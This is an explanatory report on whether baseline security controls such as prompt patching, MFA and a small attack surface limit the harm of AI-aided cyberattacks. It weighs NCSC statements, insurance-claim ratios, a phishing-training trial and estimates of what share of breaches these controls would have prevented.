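# Whether basic security practice limits the harm of AI-enabled cyberattacks

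## What does it mean to say that basic security limits the harm of AI misuse?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, copy from or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. Many attacks succeed through weaknesses that defenders have known how to fix for years, such as out-of-date software, reused passwords, or forgotten servers still reachable from the internet. Security agencies recommend much the same protections, called baseline controls or "security hygiene": installing software fixes promptly, requiring a second proof of identity at login, exposing few systems to the internet, configuring devices securely, monitoring the network for unusual activity, and keeping backups that work.

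Attackers now use AI, chiefly language models, to find and exploit such weaknesses. If AI mostly speeds up attacks that the baseline controls already stop, an organisation with those controls faces little more risk than before. AI developers need to judge whether this is true when they decide which models to release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because of its ability to find and exploit flaws in existing code. Governments need to make the same judgement when they decide how much effort to put into restricting models and how much into getting ordinary organisations to defend themselves.

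### How an intrusion works, and what gets in its way

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises organisations on security, has long taught a simple model of an attack. *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides it into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and affect. In plain terms, the attacker finds a target, gets in, moves through the network and causes a loss. One of the NCSC's case studies, an attack on a large British company, includes nearly all of these steps.

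Finding a target is largely automatic. Scanning tools search the internet for machines that respond and record which software they run, while attackers read staff profiles and other public information. An organisation's attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Firewalls and secure configuration help at this stage, because attackers can't exploit a service that is switched off, and a well-configured device reveals little about its software. In the case study, the attackers learned that an outside firm hosted the company's website and that the site had a publicly known flaw.

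To get in, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a weakness they can exploit. The NCSC sorts vulnerabilities into flaws (mistakes in design or programming), features that work as intended but can be abused, and user errors such as choosing a guessable password. The software's maker fixes a flaw by issuing an update called a patch. From then on the flaw is usually a known vulnerability, and every machine without the patch remains exposed to it. The time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine is the patch window. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a patch for it, so prompt patching doesn't help.

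Protecting against stolen passwords takes a different control, multi-factor authentication (MFA). It requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone app or a physical key, so a thief who has only the password cannot log in. Training staff to spot fraudulent emails also helps, but the NCSC warns organisations not to rely on it even against simple attacks, because people are busy and receive many messages.

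The British company's security failed twice at this stage. The attackers used the known flaw in the website to plant code there, and the code then used another known flaw to infect more than 300 computers that visited the site from the company's own network. Up-to-date patches on the web server and the staff computers would have stopped the attack.

An infected laptop seldom holds what the attacker is after, but it gives the attacker the same access as its user. The attacker usually then looks for an administrator's account, to install software and take over more machines with it. Access controls limit this movement by restricting each account to what its owner's job requires and by barring administrators from reading email or browsing the web from their administrator accounts. Network monitoring can also expose attackers at this stage, as it did at the British company while they were mapping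 the network and picking out important users.

The loss may be stolen data, a diverted payment or ransomware, malicious software that encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to restore them. Tested backups that are kept disconnected from the network let a victim restore the files without paying, but they can't make copied data secret again. The British company caught its attackers before they did worse, but it still faced a large bill for cleaning the infected computers.

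### One official baseline: Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed scheme that certifies organisations' basic security. The law firm Slaughter and May describes it as the recommended minimum standard of cyber security for all organisations. The current requirements, in the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* (2026), fall into five areas.

| Control area | Aim | Examples of what an organisation must do |
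|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Let the internet reach only safe and necessary services | Block unauthenticated incoming connections by default; keep firewall settings off the internet unless there is a documented need and extra protection |
| Secure configuration | Remove weak points from the way devices are set up | Delete unused accounts and software; change default passwords |
| Security update management | Close known vulnerabilities for which a fix exists | Install fixes for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days of release; retire unsupported software or cut it off from the internet |
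| User access control | Give accounts only to authorised people, with only the access they need | Use MFA on all cloud services and wherever else it is available; keep separate accounts for administration |
| Malware protection | Keep known malicious and untrusted software from running | Run up-to-date anti-malware software, or allow only approved applications |

The 14-day rule is a compromise. The NCSC considers a longer delay a serious security risk and thinks a shorter one may be impractical, but it urges organisations to install updates as soon as they can.

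The table omits some familiar protections. Cyber Essentials strongly recommends backups but does not require them for certification. Monitoring is also outside the five areas; the agency's 2016 paper listed it as an additional measure for organisations that expect more capable attackers. An organisation can also certify only a separately managed part of its network, if it can justify leaving out the rest, and the scheme does not cover the custom-built components of web applications. The term "baseline controls" is therefore somewhat wider than Cyber Essentials, and a certificate is evidence of most of these controls on the systems it covers.

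### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that basic security limits the harm of AI misuse can mean at least three things, and someone may accept one and reject the others.

The observed claim is that baseline controls would have stopped most of the AI-aided attacks seen so far. The conditional claim is that an organisation that fully applies these controls will stay at low risk even as attackers' AI improves. The aggregate claim is that baseline controls, as widely as organisations actually apply them, keep total harm from AI misuse low across all organisations. Whether the aggregate claim is true depends heavily on coverage, the share of organisations, or of systems within one organisation, where a control is actually in force.

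An invented case shows how much these can differ. Suppose a country has 1,000 organisations, of which 400 apply every baseline control and 600 do not. Attackers break into 40 of the 1,000 in the year before they take up AI, and 100 in the following year, when they use it. Investigators find that 97 of the 100 victims lacked a control that would have kept the attackers out, and that the other three had every baseline control in place.

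The observed claim is true in this country, by a margin of 97 to 3. The aggregate claim is false, because attackers broke into a tenth of all organisations in one year, more than twice as many as before, and the harm is no smaller because the victims could have prevented it. Suppose that early in the next year a new model finds zero-days in the remote-access software that nearly everyone uses, and attackers break into 80 of the 400 careful organisations. The yearly risk for a careful organisation rises from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent. The conditional claim was therefore already false at the end of the first year, even though the record looked most reassuring then.

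No one could have learned this from the first year's figures. Attackers had 600 easier targets and little reason to try hard against the other 400, so the count of three breaches among those 400 depends on where attackers went as well as how strong the controls were. Inferring the conditional claim from the observed one generally has this problem.

Either the conditional claim or the aggregate claim can be true without the other. Even if the new model never appeared and the controls held perfectly for the 400, the 600 would remain. Total harm could also stay low even though the controls fail against the best attackers, if those attackers are few or want little.

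The type of uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it, also matters here. When the uplift is in speed and volume, careless organisations suffer first, and the aggregate claim becomes harder to defend. The conditional claim is weakened only if AI lets attackers do something that the baseline controls do not stop, such as finding zero-days cheaply. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) emphasises speed and volume. It describes AI as highly likely to raise the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, and unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

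### Horne's statement and the reply to it

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched the agency's annual review on 3 November 2026 by warning of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents within months. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes him as saying that this is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He attributes it to attackers' new ability to find and exploit, at a once unimaginable scale, vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for far too long.

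Horne was predicting more harm because so many organisations have neglected the basics, though his statement is easy to hear as reassurance. It fits the observed claim and counts against the aggregate one. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the review blames "years of technical debt", meaning old systems and postponed upgrades, along with a failure to apply even basic protections.

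Horne has said much the same about serious attackers. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a lecture he gave at the defence think tank, reports his complaint that far too many significant incidents are possible "because the fundamentals are not in place". In the year to May 2026, the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and the organisations around it, and believed that about three-quarters had links to states. Together, these points suggest that state hackers also exploit basic weaknesses such as unpatched servers.

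*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a post that NCSC staff wrote three weeks after the launch, when AI-aided attacks had been rising since September. The staff came close to stating the observed claim. They wrote that the weaknesses under attack were not new, that best practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen, and that AI does not make established controls obsolete. The agency is well placed to judge, but its casework is less likely to include intruders who slip quietly past good controls. The AI tools in these attacks are noisy and easy to detect, and the staff concede that later ones may be stealthier.

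The NCSC is more guarded about the conditional claim. By Martin's account, the agency's annual review says it expects defenders to keep their structural advantage, since they own their systems and can monitor and change them, but warns that this "is not a given" and takes investment and discipline. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, is more pessimistic about the near term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

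Critics of the conditional claim go further, answering Horne that these controls have a track record only against human attackers of ordinary means and may not hold against more capable ones. Much of the reasoning is already in the NCSC's 2016 paper, which separates commodity attacks, made with tools that anyone can download, from bespoke ones, which need specialists and often a zero-day. The agency wrote that most commodity attacks are likely to fail when the basics are consistently in place, but an organisation has to assume that an attacker with bespoke capabilities will get in. Zero-days then sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, which kept them out of most attackers' hands. A well-patched organisation was therefore safe partly because the means to attack it were expensive, and AI could make them cheaper.

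Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Martin notes that in most of these cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This is consistent with Horne's diagnosis, but it doesn't show what the same models would have done if there had been no credentials to reuse.

The NCSC has since moved somewhat closer to the critics' position. Its 1 December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that progress in the most advanced AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. The NCSC now wants IT teams to expose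 less to the internet and to patch within hours, although its own Cyber Essentials rules, revised in April 2026, allow 14 days.

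## Which security controls have been shown to prevent breaches?

The NCSC now urges less exposure to the internet and faster patching, the two measures with the best evidence behind them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations and found that a smaller attack surface was the strongest predictor of fewer incidents, followed by fast patching. Evidence of this kind is fairly new. A 2021 review by Woods and Böhme concluded that nobody could yet say which security measures reduce harm.

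### From paper exercises to real attacks

In 2019 Such and colleagues took 200 publicly known vulnerabilities, found that 137 could affect a set of company networks, and assessed on paper how well the Cyber Essentials controls would deal with those 137. The controls would fully deal with 69 per cent of them and partly deal with another 29 per cent, according to Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned.

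Woods and Seymour expect real-world protection to be well below that. The exercise assumed that firms install patches on time. It also drew vulnerabilities at random, but attackers exploit only about 5 per cent of known vulnerabilities and choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort.

Woods and Seymour therefore limited their own review to studies that compared security controls, procedures or technologies using data from working systems that real attackers could reach. Each study also had to measure an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim, rather than a technical detail, such as whether an antivirus program recognises a particular virus. Of the 18 studies included, 11 came from industry and seven from universities. The studies measured too many different things for their results to be averaged, so Woods and Seymour looked for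 controls that ranked near the top in study after study.

Reducing the attack surface includes closing unneeded network ports, switching off risky services, and hardening devices, which means replacing their default settings with secure ones. In one of the studies, large American companies with more open ports showed more signs of compromise. Some exposure comes with size, though, and a company can't reduce it without doing less business. Among web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse on its network, and adding tens of security indicators to the model explained only another 3 per cent.

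The evidence on patching is more consistent. Two analyses matched insurance claims with outside scans of company networks, each using a different scanning firm's data, and both ranked patching speed second among the predictors of a claim. Coalition, a cyber insurer, found in 2023 that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 per cent more likely to claim. Policyholders using software that its maker no longer supports or patches were 3.69 times as likely to claim, the largest effect in Coalition's study.

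Insurers also found large differences between products. Coalition's policyholders were three times as likely to make a claim if they had internet-exposed devices from Fortinet, a maker of remote-access equipment. At-Bay, another insurer, recorded claims from 0.19 per cent of firms that ran their own Microsoft Exchange email server, compared with 0.14 per cent of firms using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07 per cent using Google's. The gap may exist because cloud providers patch the email servers for their customers. But firms that run their own email servers may also have older systems, and the insurers' figures can't separate these explanations.

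### Reading the ratios from insurance claims

The most quoted ranking of individual controls comes from the insurance broker Marsh. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, analysts matched security questionnaires that client firms had filled in with a year of American claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. They turned every answer into a yes or a no and calculated one ratio for each control:

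ratio = (probability of a claim among firms answering "no") ÷ (probability of a claim among firms answering "yes")

A ratio of 2 means firms without the control were twice as likely to report a claim as firms with it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. "Claim" here includes events that a firm reported to its insurer but that caused no insured loss.

| Control | What a "yes" meant | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
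| Hardening | Tools automatically enforce and reapply secure settings | 5.58 |
| Privileged access management | The firm manages administrator rights on staff computers with a dedicated tool | 2.92 |
| Endpoint monitoring | Advanced security software runs on individual devices | 2.23 |
| Logging and monitoring | A security team or contractor watches the network and has set alert thresholds | 2.19 |
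| Patching of high-severity flaws | The firm aims to patch within seven days | 2.19 |
| Training | Staff receive simulated phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 |
| Patching of critical flaws | The firm aims to patch within seven days | 1.57 |
| Email filtering | A tool tests attachments in isolation before delivery | 1.56 |
| MFA | The firm requires it for remote access, administrator accounts and the most sensitive systems | 1.44 |

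The figure for hardening is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on the 4 per cent of firms that lacked this control. About 9.6 per cent of all firms reported a claim that year. If the ratio, the share of firms with hardening and the overall claim rate all come from the same firms, the yearly risk was about 8 per cent with hardening and 45 per cent without it. Firms without such a common control probably lacked others too, which would also raise the ratio. Risk remained substantial even among the firms with hardening, roughly one in twelve of which reported a claim.

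A control with a smaller ratio can offer more room for improvement if fewer firms use it. Only 24 per cent of firms aimed to patch high-severity flaws within a week. The same arithmetic gives a yearly risk of about 5 per cent for those firms and 11 per cent for the rest. If patching speed caused the whole difference, getting every firm to patch that fast would nearly halve the overall rate of claims, from 9.6 to 5 per cent. Getting the last 4 per cent of firms to harden their systems would lower it only to about 8 per cent.

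Marsh warns readers not to combine the ratios. The analysts looked at each control separately, and firms that have one tend to have the others, so the product of the top three ratios, 36, does not mean that a firm with all three controls is 36 times safer than a firm with none.

In the two patching rows, the ratio is lower for critical flaws than for high-severity ones, even though critical flaws are more dangerous and a firm should gain more by fixing them quickly. A likely reason is that about half of the firms aimed to fix critical flaws within a week, while only the best-run IT departments held themselves to the same deadline for high-severity flaws. If so, the 2.19 for high-severity flaws partly measures how well a firm runs its IT.

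### Why MFA protects accounts better than organisations

MFA's place at the bottom of the table is surprising, because it has the best results of any control in studies of individual accounts. Woods and Seymour cite a 2023 Microsoft study in which MFA cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. In a similar study of Google accounts, MFA tied to the user's own device stopped 94 per cent of attacks that began with phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks. Both companies were testing their own products and might not have published a poor result, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between Microsoft's 99 per cent reduction and the roughly 31 per cent implied by Marsh's figure of 1.44.

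Marsh McLennan blames patchy rollout of multi-factor authentication (MFA). The three MFA questions, taken separately, had ratios of 1.25 for remote access, 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most sensitive systems. Only firms that answered yes to all three had clearly fewer claims.

Small gaps in MFA coverage can greatly increase a firm's risk. Suppose a hypothetical firm has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1 per cent chance of takeover in a year, and that MFA cuts this chance by 99 per cent. Without MFA, the firm is almost certain to lose at least one account. With MFA on every account, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, but if the rollout misses 50 accounts, it is about 45 per cent. Real attackers succeed more often than this because they look for the unprotected accounts.

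Differences between attackers may also matter. In the Google study, codes sent by text message worked less well against targeted attacks, and a determined criminal can bypass them by hijacking the victim's phone number. Woods and Seymour suggest that Marsh works with large organisations, which attract attackers who can do this.

Confounding is another problem, because a third factor may affect both whether a firm has the control and whether it suffers a breach. One study in the review found that 69 per cent of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, against 81 per cent of those without it. MFA does not help a firm recover its files, so the difference is probably because firms with MFA are better prepared in general. Confounding of this kind makes MFA look more effective than it is. By contrast, the ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, taken at face value, mean that firms with those forms of MFA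 had more claims. This may be due to chance, or firms in greater danger may adopt MFA sooner, which would hide some of its benefit.

The findings also differ partly because they measure different outcomes. An account study counts only account takeovers, while an insurer's records include every kind of attack. MFA on staff accounts does not stop an intruder who exploits an unpatched server. A control could completely block one route into a network and still reduce total claims only modestly.

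### An attempt to isolate cause and effect

In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues addressed the problem that firms at greater risk of attack buy more security. They used a survey that Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics conducted in 2020 and 2021. It was sent to 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees. The law required firms to answer, and 81 per cent did. Each firm reported which of 20 security measures it had and whether it had dealt with a cyberattack in the previous 12 months.

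In the raw data, firms with more security measures had more incidents. Firms often buy security after an attack, and firms that attract attackers have more reason to buy it even before one. A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the security measures or the incidents came first.

Economists handle this with an instrumental variable, something that leads firms to adopt more controls but has no other connection with whether they suffer an attack. Gandal and colleagues used a security directive that Israel's National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017, well before the 12 months that the survey covered. Of the firms that answered, 993 knew of the directive, and 384 of those said they had fully carried it out. The researchers compared firms that fully followed the directive with firms that knew of it but followed it only partly or not at all.

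Before adjustment, 42 per cent of firms that followed the directive reported an incident, against 49 per cent of the others, a gap of 7 percentage points. Firms that followed it were also about 15 points more likely to have all six controls that the researchers classed as basic. If those extra controls explain the whole gap in incidents, having all six lowers a firm's chance of an incident by about 7/15, or 47 percentage points. After the researchers allowed for size, revenue, industry and use of online services, the estimate was 38 points.

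The six controls are strong passwords, up-to-date systems, two-factor authentication, malware detection software, using only supported software, and encryption. Having all six lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent for the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, use cloud services and sell online. For these firms, going from 13 to 18 of the survey's 20 measures lowers the chance from 81 to 58 per cent.

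This is better evidence of cause and effect than the insurance ratios, but it is imprecise. The study's standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5, and the p-value is 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An "incident" also included attempted attacks that security staff had to deal with, so 42 per cent is not the share of well-protected firms that attackers broke into. Only about a tenth of firms with an incident reported any harm, too few for the researchers to study damage.

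The method also requires that the directive affected incidents only through the controls a firm adopted. Gandal and colleagues treat following the directive as a sign of vigilance, but a vigilant firm probably also configures its controls better and responds faster to alerts. Some of the 38 points may therefore come from this extra care instead of the controls. Gandal and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too low, because some firms may have followed the directive only after an attack. Both effects are plausible, and the survey cannot show which is larger.

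### Having a control and having it work

Woods and Seymour concluded that how a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, so they found no support for laws that require particular controls. Later insurance data suggests the same. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that by 2025 MFA had become nearly universal among the firms Marsh studies, so having it no longer distinguished safe firms from unsafe ones.

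Marsh's analysts therefore looked at how thoroughly firms used their controls. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) summarises the results. Each additional 25 per cent of a firm's computers covered by endpoint detection and response, software that watches a device for suspicious behaviour, was associated with a 10 per cent lower likelihood of a breach. If the same reduction applies at each step, a firm with full coverage is about a third less likely to be breached than one with none. Firms whose MFA could withstand phishing were 9 per cent less likely to be breached than firms with weaker forms.

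According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), firms also did better when their detection software could block suspicious activity rather than only report it, and when they had automated their patching.

Marsh found that firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to suffer a serious incident, which put response planning fifth among the controls. This is hard to read as a protective effect, because a rehearsal does not keep attackers out of a network. Marsh suggests that planning leads firms to improve their other defences. That may be true, but firms that hold rehearsals may also have been more careful to begin with.

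Misconfigured controls account for a large share of the losses recorded by the cyber insurer Resilience. Its *What nearly five years of claims data reveals about manufacturing cyber risk* covers manufacturers' claims from March 2021 to February 2026. Ransomware made up about 12 per cent of the claims but 90 per cent of the losses. About 26 per cent of all losses came from MFA that a firm had set up wrongly or not enforced on every account, and 8 per cent came from a complete lack of MFA. Another 13 per cent came from attacks on software vulnerabilities.

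These figures support the conclusion that a firm can have MFA, truthfully tell its insurer so, and still suffer an attack that MFA should have prevented. They do not mean that faulty MFA is worse than none. If nine in ten of the manufacturers had MFA, then the losses from lacking it, averaged over the firms without it, would be nearly three times as high per firm as the losses from misconfiguring it. The most expensive ransomware attack in the data was also traced to misconfigured MFA, so one event may account for much of the 26 per cent.

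One study in Woods and Seymour's review found that ransomware victims with backups were no less likely to pay the ransom than victims without them. However, victims that could restore their systems paid in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for those that could not.

### Training against phishing

Training is where the insurance data and experimental evidence disagree most. In Marsh's 2023 data, annual phishing exercises ranked ahead of MFA with a ratio of 1.76, and in 2025 awareness training ranked fourth among all controls. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of training. None of the 18 studies in the 2024 review had run such a trial for any control. Over eight months, the trial sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system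 in California, and randomly varied the training employees received after falling for one.

Phishing training made very little difference, reducing the rate at which employees fell for simulated emails by less than two percentage points. Employees who had recently completed the yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent very little time on the training material that appeared after they clicked.

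The trial took place in a single organisation and measured clicks, not breaches, so it does not rule out every benefit of training. For example, staff who report a suspicious email can help even if their colleagues click on it. But random assignment avoids the main weakness of Marsh's figure, which is that firms that run phishing exercises also tend to do other things well. Training is probably a sign of a careful firm and does little itself to prevent breaches. Marsh's 2025 data gives training some support, because realistic and up-to-date exercises were associated with better outcomes than frequent ones were.

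Controls that still work after someone falls for a phishing email are a safer investment. In Resilience's data, phishing was behind nearly all claims for transfer fraud, in which a criminal tricks a firm into sending money to the wrong account. The insurer recommends confirming any change of payment details through a second channel and requiring two people to approve large transfers, neither of which depends on an employee recognising the email as false.

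### The 92 per cent figure for Cyber Essentials

The British Cyber Essentials certificate covers a set of security controls. In November 2024, Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance, wrote in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that organisations with the certificate are 92 per cent less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without it. The figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. An earlier version, based on claims from 2022, put the difference at 80 per cent. Pye Tait Consulting explain that this version compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same insurance policy, so it held the terms of cover constant, but not the kind of organisation.

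The two groups may well differ in other ways. Most organisations that Pye Tait surveyed thought they would probably have adopted the controls even without the scheme, and the evaluators note that such organisations may have been more inclined towards security from the start. Certified organisations also rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among those that had never held a certificate. The scheme may have caused some of that worry by teaching people about the risks, but worried organisations are also more likely to apply. Pye Tait could not match the two survey groups on other characteristics.

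However, such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole reduction. A 92 per cent reduction means that uncertified organisations were about twelve times as likely to claim. A background trait such as general carefulness could produce that gap alone only if it made claims at least twelve times less likely, and nothing else in this literature has an effect of that size. Many organisations also apply the controls without seeking a certificate, and their presence in the uncertified group makes the scheme look less effective than it is. The controls probably reduce claims, but by much less than 92 per cent.

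A fairer test would study firms that certified in order to bid for government contracts, some of which require the certificate. These firms are less likely to be unusually careful than firms that volunteer. Researchers could compare the firms' claims before and after certification, with similar firms that did not bid as a control group.

The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* says the scheme's designers chose the five control areas to stop attacks that come from the internet and use publicly known tools. The low rate of claims therefore shows that the controls work against the attackers most small organisations face, but it is little evidence of how well they work against more capable ones.

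### Gaps in the evidence

Researchers know most about the controls they can observe from outside a firm. An internet scan shows open ports, old software and missing patches, but not whether anyone reads the security alerts or restricts administrator accounts. For internal controls like these, researchers have to rely on firms' own answers to questionnaires. Woods and Seymour call this a searchlight effect and advise against reading much into the lack of findings on internal controls. The high rank of attack surface and patching may partly reflect how easy they are to measure, although attackers can also see these weaknesses from outside when they choose a target.

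Commercial bias is a smaller concern than the sources of the data suggest. Insurers, brokers and security companies produced most of the data, often without publishing their full methods, and security companies have products to sell. But the measures that ranked highest are mostly routine maintenance that a firm's own IT staff can do with free public guidance. If marketing had shaped the results, products would probably have ranked higher.

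The age of the evidence is harder to overcome. The Israeli survey and Marsh's 2023 ratios cover attacks from 2019 to 2021, before attackers had capable language models. Even Resilience's data stops in February 2026, seven months before the rise in AI-aided attacks that the NCSC has described. Woods and Seymour had already pointed out in 2024 that none of the controls they reviewed would stop a faked video of a company's chief executive, because the forger doesn't need access to the company's network. They also cautioned against overstating this problem, since patching and attack surface have mattered for decades.

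Nearly all of these figures, including the 5.58 for hardening, also compare different firms at the same time, so they include any benefit a careful firm gets from attackers choosing easier targets. If AI makes attacks so easy that criminals no longer need to choose between targets, careful firms lose that benefit and keep only the protection that comes from the controls blocking attacks. How much protection remains will differ by control. Closing a port works however fast the attacker is, but the value of patching within seven days depends on how long attackers need to exploit a new flaw.

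## How many breaches would the basics have stopped, and what gets past them?

Most studies of individual controls compare firms that have a control with firms that lack it. Another approach is to examine past breaches and work out what fraction of them baseline controls would have stopped. This fraction is the preventable share, and the observed claim is about its size for AI-aided attacks. Estimates for attacks in general range from 38 per cent to over 98 per cent, largely because researchers have counted different things.

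### How researchers estimate a preventable share

Researchers reconstruct each attack step by step and identify which control would have stopped it at each step. A breach counts as preventable if the controls being assessed would have blocked a step the attacker needed.

Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, applied this method to 45 real incidents from the files of a company that manages security for other organisations. They drew each incident as a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back to the events that caused it and marks whether each event needed all of its causes or only one. The tree for one Black Basta ransomware attack has three main branches, which cover how the attackers entered the network, spread through it and encrypted the files. The researchers judged that secure configuration could have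 blocked steps in the first branch, and stricter control of accounts could have blocked steps in the second.

The five Cyber Essentials controls would have stopped 17 of the 45 incidents (38 per cent) on their own, based on the whole opening phase of each attack. The figure rises to 25 (56 per cent) if the researchers consider only the earliest events in that phase. Stopping nearly all the other incidents would also have required measures outside the scheme, such as monitoring or staff education. Firewalls and secure configuration were relevant to 39 of the incidents and patching to only 19, a smaller role than the insurance studies would suggest.

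With the extra measures added, all 45 incidents count as preventable. The method makes that result almost inevitable, because the researchers already knew each attacker's route and counted only the steps for which they had found a control. A defender has to choose controls without this hindsight and cover many routes that no attacker will ever try.

### What the best-known figures measure

The highest figure, 98.5 per cent, comes from a 2019 paper exercise on Cyber Essentials by Such, Ciholas and colleagues. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* studied four real small firms: a finance company, a scientific services group, a web developer and a hotel business. The figure covers both the flaws that the controls would fully deal with and 40 that they would only partly deal with. An evaluation published by the UK government rounds it up to 99 per cent.

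This is a share of software flaws, not of breaches. A single unprotected flaw can be enough for a breach, and most flaws never lead to one.

In 38 of the 40 cases counted as "partly", the protection was a patch that the software's maker had yet to release. The controls therefore deal with 69 per cent of the flaws before those patches arrive, and with 97 per cent afterwards if every firm installs them. Such and colleagues assumed almost perfect compliance, which even the four firms they studied would have found difficult. The web developer, for example, had to keep vulnerable browsers to test its customers' sites. They also left out phishing, malicious insiders and targeted attacks.

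The 65 per cent figure is based on actual breaches, but the evidence behind it is thin. A security engineer who had worked at Google and Stripe published it in APNIC's *Three security invariants could prevent 65% of breaches* (2025), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses. The engineer collected public accounts of about 70 breaches, used AI software to write a technical analysis of each, and then had reasoning models judge which controls could have prevented it. Three controls would have prevented over 65 per cent of the breaches:

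- a physical key that users must touch to log in
- a rule that servers may contact only approved internet addresses
- a rule that computers may run only approved software

These three controls are stricter than the usual basics. Cyber Essentials accepts weaker forms of MFA, does not require limits on outgoing connections, and lets most organisations use anti-malware software instead of a list of approved software. An organisation could hold the certificate without having any of the three. The engineer also found that public accounts rarely describe a victim's internal systems, so the models had little evidence about whether a control would have worked there. The sample included most of the famous breaches, which may not resemble ordinary ones.

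The American telecoms company Verizon has much more data, but it doesn't estimate what share of breaches could have been prevented. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break (2026). Attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31 per cent of cases, up from 20 per cent a year earlier, and through stolen or guessed credentials in 13 per cent. Vulnerabilities were the most common route for the first time in the report's 19-year history. The credentials figure fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to persuade someone to hand over information or access.

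The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) cites two larger figures from the same report in support of basic controls. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39 per cent of breaches, and 62 per cent of breaches involved a human element, such as a mistake or a successful trick.

Attackers used credentials in 39 per cent of breaches but got in with them in only 13 per cent. In most of the 39 per cent, they probably entered by another route and used credentials later. MFA on remote logins would not have kept those intruders out, although limits on administrator accounts might have slowed them down. The hospital trial of phishing training suggests that training would have prevented few of the 62 per cent of breaches that involved the human element. The two groups also overlap, so adding the percentages would count some breaches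 twice.

### From preventable breaches to harm avoided

Even an accurate preventable share would overstate how much harm the controls avoid in practice. A rough formula shows why:

share of harm avoided = share of harm that comes from preventable breaches × chance that the control works as installed × chance that the attacker does not get in another way

Suppose that preventable breaches cause 65 per cent of all harm, that the missing control would have worked in 80 per cent of cases, and that 30 per cent of the attackers it blocked would have found another way in. The control would then have prevented 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 36 per cent, of all harm. The 80 and 30 per cent figures are invented, and none of the three estimates provides real ones.

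The estimates don't supply the first number either, because they count breaches or flaws, not the damage each one did. Ransomware, for example, accounted for few of the claims in Resilience's data but most of the losses. A control that stopped many small breaches but missed the ransomware would prevent a large share of breaches and save little money.

The second term accounts for faulty installation. *Mind the security gap*, a University of Strathclyde study, notes that British organisations have suffered high-profile compromises while holding a Cyber Essentials certificate. When analysts look back at a breach and name the missing control, they usually assume it would have worked perfectly on every system.

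Attackers also adapt to the controls they meet. The engineer in the APNIC post compares a company to a house with ten doors, where a burglar will use the one door left unlocked. Verizon's data has signs of this. The company reports that people have become better at spotting phishing emails and that attackers are moving to mobile phones, where click rates are 40 per cent higher. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) adds that pretexting, often by phone call, has become a more common first step in ransomware attacks.

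A blocked attacker may also move on to a different victim, in which case the protected firm avoids the harm but the total stays the same. Ordinary criminals are especially likely to do this, since they usually care more about getting paid than about whom they rob. A control therefore reduces total harm only through the attacks it prevents altogether.

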